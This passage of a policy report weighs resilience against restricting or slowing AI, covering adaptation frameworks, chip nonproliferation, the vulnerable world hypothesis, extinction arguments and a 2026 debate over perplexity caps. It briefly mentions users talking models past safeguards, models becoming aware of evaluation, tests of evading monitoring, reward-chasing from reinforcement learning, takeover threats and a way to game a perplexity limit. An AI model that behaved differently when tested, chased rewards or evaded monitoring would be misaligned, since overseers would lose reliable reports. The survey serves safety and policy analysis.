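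She doesn't promise that the strategy will succeed. If several new forms of misuse arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption, international turmoil and a danger of losing control of AI, she would not be optimistic about humanity's chances. The strategy could also fail against a single threat. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's laptops much better at hacking, leaving hardly any buffer. Or power grid operators might find their security practices too difficult to overhaul.

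Toner does not extend this argument to AI takeover. People have long experience of new technologies that give criminals more powerful tools, and have usually adapted, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves, so she is much less hopeful that adapting as they go will work against takeover.

Her disagreement with people who call for nonproliferation may be smaller than it appears. When she presses them, many take a position close to hers. They want open releases delayed by a year or two so that defenders can get ready, and they worry about takeover at least as much as about terrorists. She still disagrees with anyone who wants to permanently keep a fixed capability from spreading, or who thinks that no realistic delay would be long enough.

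### Where a defense can interrupt the harm

If there is a buffer, people still have to decide what to build during it, and Bernardi and colleagues offer a method. They separate measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who has them from measures that reduce the harm once a capability has spread. They call the second kind adaptation and compare it to climate policy, where countries cut emissions and also build sea walls for the warming they fail to prevent. They want adaptation to complement controls on AI because safeguards can fail. People with a model's weights can cheaply strip out its safeguards, and people without them can often talk the model into ignoring its rules. Weights also leak, as happened when Meta gave its Llama model to selected researchers on request and it was online for anyone within a week.

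Their method breaks every harm into five steps, which they illustrate with spear phishing, where a criminal sends a message designed to deceive one particular person. A company develops a general-purpose model that writes well (development), and the model becomes available to the public (diffusion). A criminal uses it to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer (use). One employee believes the email, and the criminal gets into the manufacturer's confidential files (initial harm). The criminal sells the files to a foreign government, which copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it, and people eventually die as a result (impact).

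The developer can act on the first two steps, for example by training the model to refuse such requests or by releasing it gradually. The other three steps come after the model has been developed and has spread, and each has its own type of intervention.

Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The arms manufacturer can make its employees' names and addresses hard for outsiders to find, and the state can punish such crimes reliably enough to deter people. Defense reduces the chance that the emails work if the criminal sends them anyway. The company can train its staff, install software that flags suspicious messages, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. Remedy limits the harm if the criminal gets the files. The company can keep false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer doesn't know which designs to trust.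 The government can give engineers reasons not to work for the foreign state, because documents are often of little use without someone who has the practical knowledge.

None of these measures has to be perfect. If avoidance, defense and remedy each halved the expected damage, together they would reduce it to an eighth. But AI also increases the number of attacks. A criminal who could send ten times as many convincing emails would still do about 25% more damage than before, even with all three layers in place. Layers therefore need to be added faster than attacks multiply.

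Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to three larger threats. They give the measures as examples and don't claim these are the best ones.

| Threat | Avoidance | Defense | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked material that misleads voters | Laws against election interference; checks that account holders are human | Public awareness campaigns; records of where an image or video came from | Open investigations; in extreme cases, a new election |
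| Terrorist cyberattacks on infrastructure | International agreements to prosecute attackers; better detection of intruders | AI tools that find and fix software flaws; shared warnings | Backup systems; rehearsed repairs; compensation |
| AI making high-stakes decisions without effective human oversight | Limits on automation in some industries and government roles | Human approval of important decisions; audits; protection for whistleblowers | Removal of harmful AI decision-makers; shared incident reports |

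The scheme works best for the first two threats, which involve an attacker who needs several things to go right. It is weaker for the third, because a harmful AI decision-maker can be removed only if somebody still has the authority to do it and the organization can manage without the system. Most of the useful work would have to happen earlier, at the avoidance stage, and limits on automation are much like the restrictions that adaptation was supposed to make less necessary.

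In this framework, resilience is a society's capacity to keep adapting by repeatedly identifying risks, choosing responses, putting them into practice and checking whether they worked. Bernardi and colleagues think a society can do some of this before any damage occurs. They cite two US research agencies that funded work on protecting infrastructure because the agencies expected AI to become good at finding software flaws. Britain's record on older dangers is mixed. Speed limits and safety campaigns have helped reduce pedestrian deaths, but it took decades to do much about smoking after people widely understood that it was harmful.

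Smoking is the more worrying precedent because action was slow even though the harm was known. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI could create new problems faster than institutions can act on the old ones, and that some harms become harder to fix if left alone. For example, a government can retrain a few thousand clerks at the start of automation more easily than it can calm a country after mass unemployment has angered millions of people.

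### Many defenses instead of one barrier

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have argued that AI is a "normal technology" that will change the economy over decades, because firms take a long time to reorganize around it. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they concede that this slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from misuse. An attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out without reorganizing anything. Their case for resilience therefore has to rest on the offense-defense balance, which is whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more.

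Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint, which could disappear if one discovery made models much cheaper to train. A country that had put all its effort into nonproliferation would then have few other defenses. Resilience consists of many separate defenses in many places, so the failure of one does less damage. They think adversaries can match the best models within months, and they conclude that the urgent task is to prepare for what happens after that. Like Toner, they accept short delays because defenders can use the time.

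Their best evidence comes from software security. For years, programmers have had tools called fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs until something breaks and find flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, including attackers, but they became mainly a defensive tool because defenders paid for much of their development and had fuller access to the systems they were testing. The internet also brought worms that spread from computer to computer and did billions of dollars' worth of damage. Companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, issuing fixes faster, and paying outsiders to report flaws, and governments didn't limit who could own a computer.

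This history is encouraging but not conclusive. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that attackers had a clear advantage for a time, when 15-year-olds could take down the biggest shopping sites. Modern AI agents can also do more than fuzzers. A fuzzer detects that a program has crashed, and a skilled person has to turn that crash into an attack, but the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face both found flaws and exploited them. For defenders, finding a flaw is often easier than getting the fix installed. WannaCry, for example, spread through hospital computers that had not been patched.

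Kapoor and Narayanan agree that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are in real danger. They see company programs such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing as important but insufficient. They want help for organizations that cannot afford security teams, including staged attacks that use AI to find their weaknesses. In biology, they would focus on what an attacker has to do after getting information from a model. The attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can tighten access to all of these without restricting AI. Such measures also work against attackers who don't use AI.

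Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments have done so little to build resilience because it requires a great many people to cooperate. A legislature has to approve the money, agencies have to work together, and someone has to send timely warnings to thousands of hospitals and water companies. In the United States, too many officials can block such a program, and procedures slow down those that aren't blocked. A president, by contrast, can restrict an AI company by order, and the restriction feels fair because the burden falls on the firms that create the risk. As evidence of the gridlock, Kapoor and Narayanan say they have yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides of the debate support.

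Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation is convincing, but it raises a problem for their own proposal. A government that cannot do the ordinary work of resilience in ten years is unlikely to do it in the few months they think a delay would provide. They reply that the country has to get better at making policy anyway, because AI won't be the last powerful technology. They also expect that failing to invest now will push governments toward harsher and less effective controls later. Whether one agrees depends largely on whether a competent government program to protect thousands of small organizations seems more achievable than effective control over a handful of large ones.

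### Deciding which technologies are defensive

Toner, Bernardi and Kapoor mostly take the order in which technologies arrive as given. Nick Bostrom proposes changing that order by speeding up technologies that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it, an idea he calls differential technological development. The order matters because defenses are more useful when they arrive before the danger. A vaccine factory, for example, is worth far more if it opens the year before a pandemic than the year after.

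The best-known recent version comes from Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In late November 2023 he published "My techno-optimism", a 10,000-word essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin called his position "d/acc", a play on "e/acc" (effective accelerationism), whose followers want to speed up technology in general. The magazine Big Think gives the full phrase as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin included "decentralized" and "democratic" because he fears concentrated power as well as attacks. He wants defenses that people can run for themselves, such as vaccines that a small country can manufacture, and rules that the public can challenge.

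Buterin's followers consider a technology defensive if it shifts the offense-defense balance toward defense. An indoor air filter clearly qualifies because it protects everybody in the room from most airborne germs, including new ones, and has no obvious use in an attack. A program that finds software flaws is a less clear case, since it helps whoever runs it first. AI tools for designing proteins are even harder to classify because they have made vaccine development quicker and cheaper, and may do the same for pathogens. Weapons are a poor fit even when they are intended for defense. Buterin has warned that weapons built to help one country under attack may be used in a very different war a year later.

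Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, doubts that "defensive technology" is a meaningful category. "Defensive of who, from what?" he asked Big Think. Almost anyone can claim the word, including a government that conducts surveillance or a company that holds a monopoly. The objection applies to some of the most useful protections. For example, a system that detects epidemics early from people's posts about their symptoms would also let the authorities see who is ill and where they live.

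Weyl's objection works against any fixed list of good technologies, and Big Think concedes that no such list is possible. The objection is weaker against comparisons between technologies. Someone who can't say exactly where defense ends can still see that an air filter is less useful to a murderer than a protein-design tool, and a funder with a limited budget only has to choose what to fund next. However, AI itself is one of the unclear cases, and it attracts far more money than air filters do.

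A developer can try to get around this by choosing who receives a tool first. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a biodefense program in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, which used Buterin's term "defensive acceleration". The company gives vetted developers and US government partners access to a model, GPT-Rosalind, to work on detecting and responding to disease. The vetting makes the model defensive, since the same model might be dangerous in other hands. But a large AI company decides who passes, which is hard to reconcile with "decentralized and democratic".

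Decentralized systems have no one in charge, so it may be unclear who pays for maintenance or who can step in when a local failure starts to spread. Buterin has also argued that an attacker's advantage in one field need not be fatal, because defenders' advantages in other fields can compensate. That may be true in war, but it is hard to see how it would help in an epidemic, since even the best computer security would not slow a biological virus.

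Buterin, who coined "d/acc", worries that progress in advanced AI may come in sudden jumps that leave one company far ahead of everyone else. He would begin by making users, deployers and developers legally liable for harm. If that proved too little, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Chips would need fresh authorization every week from several international bodies, and would stop working without it. This would lengthen the adaptation buffer by much harsher means than anything Toner suggests.

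### Who is acting, and with what money

The largest pledge comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that was once all of OpenAI. When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in 2025, the foundation received 26% of it. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued that stake at around $130 billion in March 2026. The foundation has promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience, but has not given a date or said how much each will get. It also planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year across all its programs, compared with about $7.6 million in 2024.

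Wojciech Zaremba, a cofounder of OpenAI, runs the resilience program. His *Resilience in the age of AI* names four areas for the program's first grants: engineered disease, computer security, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. In computer security, he wants to help organizations that are important to society but cannot spend as much as large companies. By mid-2026 the program was finalizing more than $130 million in grants, a large sum for a new program but only slightly more than the WannaCry attack cost Britain's health service.

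Zaremba defends the program by comparing AI to fire and electricity, arguing that no technology of this kind ever became safe on its own. Fire burned down whole cities until people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire departments and building codes. After Thomas Edison's power station lit up part of Manhattan in 1882, electricity caused fires and killed workers and bystanders, and some cities debated giving it up. Engineers responded with insulated wires and circuit breakers, and people later set up independent laboratories to test products and wrote a national electrical code. These measures made electricity safe enough for a child to turn on a light.

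The comparison supports Zaremba's main point, that safety came from a great many people outside the companies selling the technology. It also shows how late they came, since survivors wrote the building codes after cities had burned. Zaremba admits that protection from fire took millennia and protection from electricity took decades, while AI allows only years. A good building code keeps working because fire doesn't adapt to it, but a criminal who learns about a new defense can look for a way around it. Zaremba doesn't discuss this difference, which makes fire and electricity better models for accidents with AI than for misuse.

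In February 2026, OpenAI itself gave $7.5 million to a fund for independent research on keeping AI systems under human control, which the British government's AI Security Institute created. In September it committed $1 billion to protecting essential services from cyberattack, starting in the United States. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes the support as AI tools, training and technical help. A hospital without enough staff to install updates may benefit less from this support than from a smaller amount of cash.

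Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has offered the most detailed list of defenses from anyone running an AI company. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published in January 2026, pairs each of the main dangers with countermeasures. He expects much more from some of these countermeasures than from others.

He recommends defending against engineered disease with safeguards on AI models, legislation, and physical protections such as early detection, air purification and rapid vaccine development. But he thinks people should have limited expectations of the physical protections, because a pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organized quickly for enormous numbers of people. For now, he concludes, the main defense must be stopping models from helping attackers. He is more hopeful about computer security, where defenders might keep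 up with attackers if they invest enough. He thinks only comparably powerful AI could defend against a government that uses AI to seize power, and he would deny advanced chips to China, supply AI to democracies, and outlaw the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. He also wants close scrutiny of AI companies, including his own.

Amodei thus supports building defenses in computer security, but in biology he relies largely on controlling the models, the kind of measure that adaptation was meant to supplement. He had previously asked mainly for laws that made companies disclose their safety tests. Later in 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that the risks had clearly arrived and compared AI models to airplanes. He called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models by outside experts, and for a government power to block a release that posed unacceptable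 risks in any of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

### What the companies stand to gain

A company that sells AI benefits from the view that safety depends on hospitals, schools and governments becoming more resilient, because it can go on releasing models while they do so. In a statement that appears in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI called "AI resilience" essential, together with "iterative deployment", its policy of releasing models in stages and learning from their use. When Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced the foundation's plans in March, he wrote of the new threats that "No company can sufficiently mitigate these on its own." Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm, pledges $1 billion* quotes the post.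 Altman is right, though his claim also serves the company's interests.

The foundation's money has the same problem, because most of it is in OpenAI stock. The foundation can pay for more defenses when OpenAI does well, but OpenAI's products make some of those defenses necessary. If the stock fell by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.3 billion, more than the minimum it planned to spend in a year. Its directors would need a good deal of independence to fund work that showed OpenAI should slow down.

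Anthropic benefits in a different way. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called Amodei's January essay a marketing message as well as a sincere warning. Businesses like models that are reliable and easy to control, and a reputation for safety helps Anthropic sell to them. But Amodei says the filters that block help with biological weapons account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some models, and he worries that competitors could save money by omitting them. A law requiring every company to use such filters would remove that disadvantage and also make people safer.

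None of this shows that the argument for resilience is wrong. Toner was one of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so she is unlikely to be making excuses for the company, and Bernardi and colleagues wrote from universities and research institutes. But the companies' interest is a reason to check which parts of the argument they adopt. Toner wants new capabilities to stay private while defenders prepare, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages for the same purpose. A developer that pays for defenses but also shortens the time between releases may leave hospitals and water companies with less time to prepare than before.

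## The case for restricting or slowing AI because defenses will come too late

A hospital network that needs three years to replace its old computers can't finish within an 18-month adaptation buffer. People who want to restrict or slow AI think many other important defenses will also take too long. Some of them would keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals and terrorists, while others would slow or stop AI development for everyone. Their fears range from a terrorist's engineered virus, which might kill millions of people but leave a civilization that could recover, to human extinction, which most of those who call for a ban are trying to prevent.

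### Treating AI chips like enriched uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the training-data company Scale AI, set out a detailed plan for restricting access. They argue that attackers have the advantage in both biology and critical infrastructure. A pathogen copies itself while scientists are still looking for a treatment. An attacker needs only one software flaw to break into a power company, which may leave known flaws in place for years because it can't shut down to install a fix or because the firm that wrote the software no longer exists.

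Hendrycks and his coauthors also think that lack of skill has held back people who were willing to kill. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They fear that a similar group could do far more harm with advice from a capable model. They propose letting technologies that mainly help defenders spread freely, while governments limit who has those that mainly help attackers and whose harm can grow to a catastrophe. They leave open what to do about technologies that help attackers but cause only local damage.

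Their nonproliferation plan has three parts. One is compute security, which means knowing where advanced AI chips are, much as governments track enriched uranium. Sellers would need a license that named the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would visit data centers to check that the chips were still there. The chips could also time signals from known landmarks to calculate which country they were in, and shut down if they had been smuggled abroad.

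Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to have enough information security to keep their model weights from well-funded terrorists and from employees who might leak them on principle. They don't ask for protection against a rival superpower's best spies, a level of security that could take years to reach and drive away foreign researchers. They worry more about publication than espionage, because nobody can take back published weights. They suggest an international agreement not to release the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

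AI security covers models the public can use. Developers would filter requests and answers, check customers' identities, and train models to refuse help with weapons. A virologist with a good reason could then get help that an anonymous account could not. Governments would test the safeguards, and courts would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm.

None of these layers has to be perfect. The plan describes nonproliferation as a temporary measure that gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Helen Toner sees a similar purpose in delay, but she is less confident that chip controls will keep working.

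That confidence rests on a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. If capability depends on chips, people without many chips can't have very capable models. But developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that many took far fewer, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. So most of them would not be frontier models under California's SB 53.

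Chips still limit how many copies of a model someone can run. A criminal with eight chips might get excellent advice from a model, but couldn't run the thousands of agents needed to attack many companies at once. This limit gives some protection against cyberattacks but much less against biological attacks, where good advice from a single copy may be enough.

### What controls would cost everyone else

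Controls on AI also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan raise this objection in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which lists three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention. Such an intervention is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of harm that officials expect but have not yet seen. It burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, such as a company and its ordinary customers. It also bypasses the normal process of government, as when a president declares an emergency instead of asking a legislature for a law. A measure with more of these marks needs a stronger justification.

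These tests count more against some parts of the nonproliferation plan than others. A law requiring companies to test their models for weapons knowledge goes through a legislature and places little burden on most customers. A ban on publishing the weights of a model that is expert in virology is precautionary, and it would burden scientists who would have used the model responsibly. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves consider export controls on chips a modest step, and voluntary testing before release a milder one.

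The precaution test is hardest to apply to engineered disease, because a government that waits for proof of harm may not get it until a pandemic has begun. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution can be justified, but they think it requires stronger evidence, especially where a less restrictive measure would work. The measure they have in mind here is screening synthetic DNA orders, which would hinder an attacker without restricting anyone's use of AI.

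Their main precedent is encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s, US officials feared that criminals would use it to hide from the police. The government controlled its export, proposed a built-in way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. If the controls had worked, the public would have lost far more than anyone realized at the time.

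Supporters of nonproliferation can answer that encryption is mostly defensive, so their own rule would have let it spread. At worst, it helped criminals hide, whereas a model that helps someone design a pathogen could contribute to millions of deaths. The encryption case is still a useful warning, because the officials who restricted encryption also believed they were dealing with a dangerous technology. Kapoor and Narayanan also recall a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. At first, it would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions on the internet, but by the time it passed, it applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Legislators can narrow a restriction in this way when they have time to debate it.

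Beneficial uses are harder to protect. A model that might help a terrorist could also help a vaccine researcher, and Hendrycks and his coauthors rely on identity checks to tell the two apart. A researcher at a famous university should pass easily, but one at a small laboratory in a poor country, where an outbreak may well begin, could have more trouble proving who she is.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reject the comparison with uranium. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy, constant inspections and sometimes military force. It has worked as well as it has because nobody can build a nuclear bomb without material that is very hard to make. They see no such physical bottleneck in AI, because the basic methods are well known. They think governments could strictly enforce nonproliferation in AI only by restricting open-weight models and even paid access to private ones. They ask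 supporters of the policy where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every release or control where researchers may travel.

*Superintelligence Strategy* offers a partial answer. It opposes licensing developers and would ban the release of model weights only above a certain level of danger. That limit is clear enough today, but it is set at a fixed level of capability. As training gets cheaper, more people could build models above it, and governments would have to choose between abandoning the limit and monitoring many more of their citizens.

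### When no defense is affordable

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). No one has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and Bostrom thinks this has been luck. In the 1930s, physicists didn't know how hard it would be to make an atomic bomb. It turned out to need rare material and a huge industrial effort, but it might have been possible to make one at home from metal, glass and a battery, and no government had a plan for that.

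Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop their citizens from doing forbidden things, countries can't reliably solve problems that need all of them to cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. If one person in a million would use a home-made nuclear bomb, then 8,000 of the world's eight billion people would.

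Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Today, 15% would be about 1.2 billion deaths, more than a hundred times the UN paper's threshold for a global catastrophe. Most people would survive such an event, so his argument doesn't depend on extinction. He describes four ways devastation could happen.

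| Bostrom's name for the vulnerability | What goes wrong | His illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | A weapon becomes so simple that individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb that people can make at home |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states gain the means of mass destruction and strong reasons to use it | Nuclear rivals who could each win by attacking first |
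| Worse global warming | Huge numbers of people each benefit from doing something slightly harmful | A climate that heats up much more for each ton of carbon |
| Surprising strangelets | Scientists trigger a disaster that nobody knew was possible | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter |

Among AI harms, engineered disease is most like easy nukes, since a few people could cause it and the defenses are slow and expensive. Mass replacement of workers looks more like the global warming case, because each firm acts sensibly and the damage comes from all of them together.

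Bostrom lists four ways to make a vulnerable world stable. People could restrict technological development, change people's motives so that almost nobody wants to cause destruction, build extremely effective policing that stops crimes before they happen, or establish strong global governance. He thinks a general halt to technology is neither practical nor desirable, though slowing particular dangerous technologies may help. He also doubts that anyone could change motives thoroughly enough, since even a much smaller number of people who want to cause destruction could be too many. The remaining options are policing to stop individuals and global governance to restrain states.

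To illustrate the policing, Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI screens the recordings, and officials step in when it detects someone preparing a weapon. Bostrom doesn't recommend building this, and he warns that it could entrench a tyranny, but he argues that a civilization might have no better option if nuclear weapons were easy to make.

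A fair objection is that global surveillance is itself one of the harms this report covers, since whoever ran it would hold more power than any past dictator. Bostrom replies by comparing risks. If the black ball were certain, many people would accept surveillance to prevent a billion deaths. But it isn't certain, and Bostrom says only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. That is a good reason to look for less drastic defenses, but not to put cameras on eight billion people. The strength of the argument for AI depends on whether protection against engineered disease stays as slow and expensive as he fears.

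### Slowing down to prevent extinction

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues that researchers need to learn how to make each generation of AI safe before they build the next one. If they run out of time, he warns, the whole human species could be killed or disempowered. He therefore wants "capability restraint", the ability to slow or stop AI development when safety requires it. He is confident that people should at least develop this ability, but less sure when they should use it.

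A company that is a year ahead of its competitors can spend some of that year on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". It can also drop out of the race, but whoever stays in will still create the danger, so he also considers restraint by several companies or countries together. He is fairly pessimistic about national laws, and more so about international agreements. In his view, a company whose product might kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as good as an airline's or a nuclear power company's.

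Agreement between countries is harder, but Carlsmith thinks people often overstate how hard. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the other country is rushing, you do better to rush too, since 50% is less than 60% and you would prefer to win. If it is going slowly, rushing raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 50%, and winning is probably not worth that. So each country has reason to do whatever it expects the other to do, and both could stay slow without anyone forcing them. But this holds only if both governments believe the numbers, because one that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush whatever the other does.

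Hendrycks and his coauthors doubt that a moratorium could work, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and, without a way to check, each country would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Carlsmith warns that even an agreement that works might concentrate control of AI in very few hands, or give an advantage to authoritarian governments that cheat. He also disagrees with people who would drop technical safety research to campaign for a slowdown.

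Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems through training and don't understand in detail what they have made. When a weak system does something unexpected, its developers survive and can correct it. But a system capable of defeating humanity has options that no weaker system had, and the developers' methods must work the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't bring back for repair if it fails in flight. They want an international ban, with monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most advanced chips from 2024.

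Recent tests offer weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares. Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behavior were lower for its larger models, falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. One might have expected the opposite if greater capability made models harder to control. However, IT之家 reports that Kaplan warned the models have also become more aware of being evaluated, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a model to behave well when it recognizes a test.

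David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, was asked how societies could become more resilient to AI. He replied that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct" (Krueger, 2026). He thinks extinction could be more likely than not, and that only an international ban on building more powerful systems would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

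Krueger's argument is obviously true of a world after extinction, but it says less about what to do now than it seems to. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 60% still gives a 40% chance that people survive, and those people will need working hospitals. Defenses might also make extinction a little less likely, for example by making it harder for an AI system to take over the power grid. The argument is stronger as a claim about priorities, because time and political attention are limited and a government that believed Krueger would spend most of both on a ban.

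Without the risk of extinction, Krueger's argument loses most of its force, and so does Yudkowsky and Soares's. Carlsmith's depends on that risk less. He guesses that bioweapons and mass unemployment strengthen the general case for restraint, but he isn't sure that restraint would reduce the concentration of power, and some forms of restraint might increase it.

### Whether rivals would catch up

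Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued since September 2026 that developers must slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he lists cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as well as loss of control, so his case covers much more than extinction. But he thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a US slowdown would slow China too. Chinese companies learn a good deal from American models by training on their output and copying methods that have already worked. If American companies held each new model back for six months, their Chinese competitors would have to wait about six months longer to copy it. Limits on development itself would reduce the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

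US politicians may never feel that the country's lead in AI is big enough to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how big the lead would need to be. Nobody had a clear answer. If every lead looks too small, the promise to slow down later is unlikely to be kept.

### The exchange over pacing in late 2026

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the proposal as a starting point for shared safety standards, but also insists that companies should keep building smarter AI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve.

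Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a measure for an agreed limit. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity, in combination with other measures, until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. A language model predicts text one piece at a time by giving every possible next piece a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, its loss is the average of −ln p over a large body of text, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a lower perplexity means better predictions.

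Replying on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss reflects only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Much of the recent improvement has come from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for solving problems. OpenAI's older models show how far loss and capability can diverge.

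| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more useful. A limit of 0.89 on that measure would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

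Kaplan also fears that such a limit would lead companies that couldn't improve pretraining to do more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards instead of doing what its developers intended. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Kaplan's further concern that companies would use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Kaplan would combine several checks: tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, outside auditors working within the companies, and a delay before a new model helps to build the next one.

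Independent researchers viewed OpenAI's idea more favorably, though they found more problems with it. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a company could cheat by making a model give the letter Z no chance of appearing. The model would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. The researchers also worry that improvements companies discover but can't yet use could leak, or cause a sudden jump in capabilities when the limit ends. They still think the proposal would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party enforced it, but note that Pachocki didn't say who that would be.

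In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much such a cap might slow progress. Capability scores among open-weight models with the same perplexity rose about half as fast (plausibly 35% to 75% as fast) as they did among the best open-weight models overall. If the same held for the leading companies' models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov is far from sure that it would hold.

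Even slowing AI progress to half speed would help with future dangers, since a capability 18 months away would instead be three years away. It would not help with capabilities that the leading models already have. Those spread as other developers catch up and costs fall, and a cap on the best models doesn't slow either process. Only keeping a model private or limiting who can use it can delay their spread.

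### Delays that both sides accept

People on both sides of this dispute support short delays. Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan all accept them, and the nonproliferation plan would let vetted scientists use abilities that the general public can't. In a staged release, for instance, hospitals' software suppliers could use a model to find and fix flaws for some months before anyone else could use it to search for those flaws.

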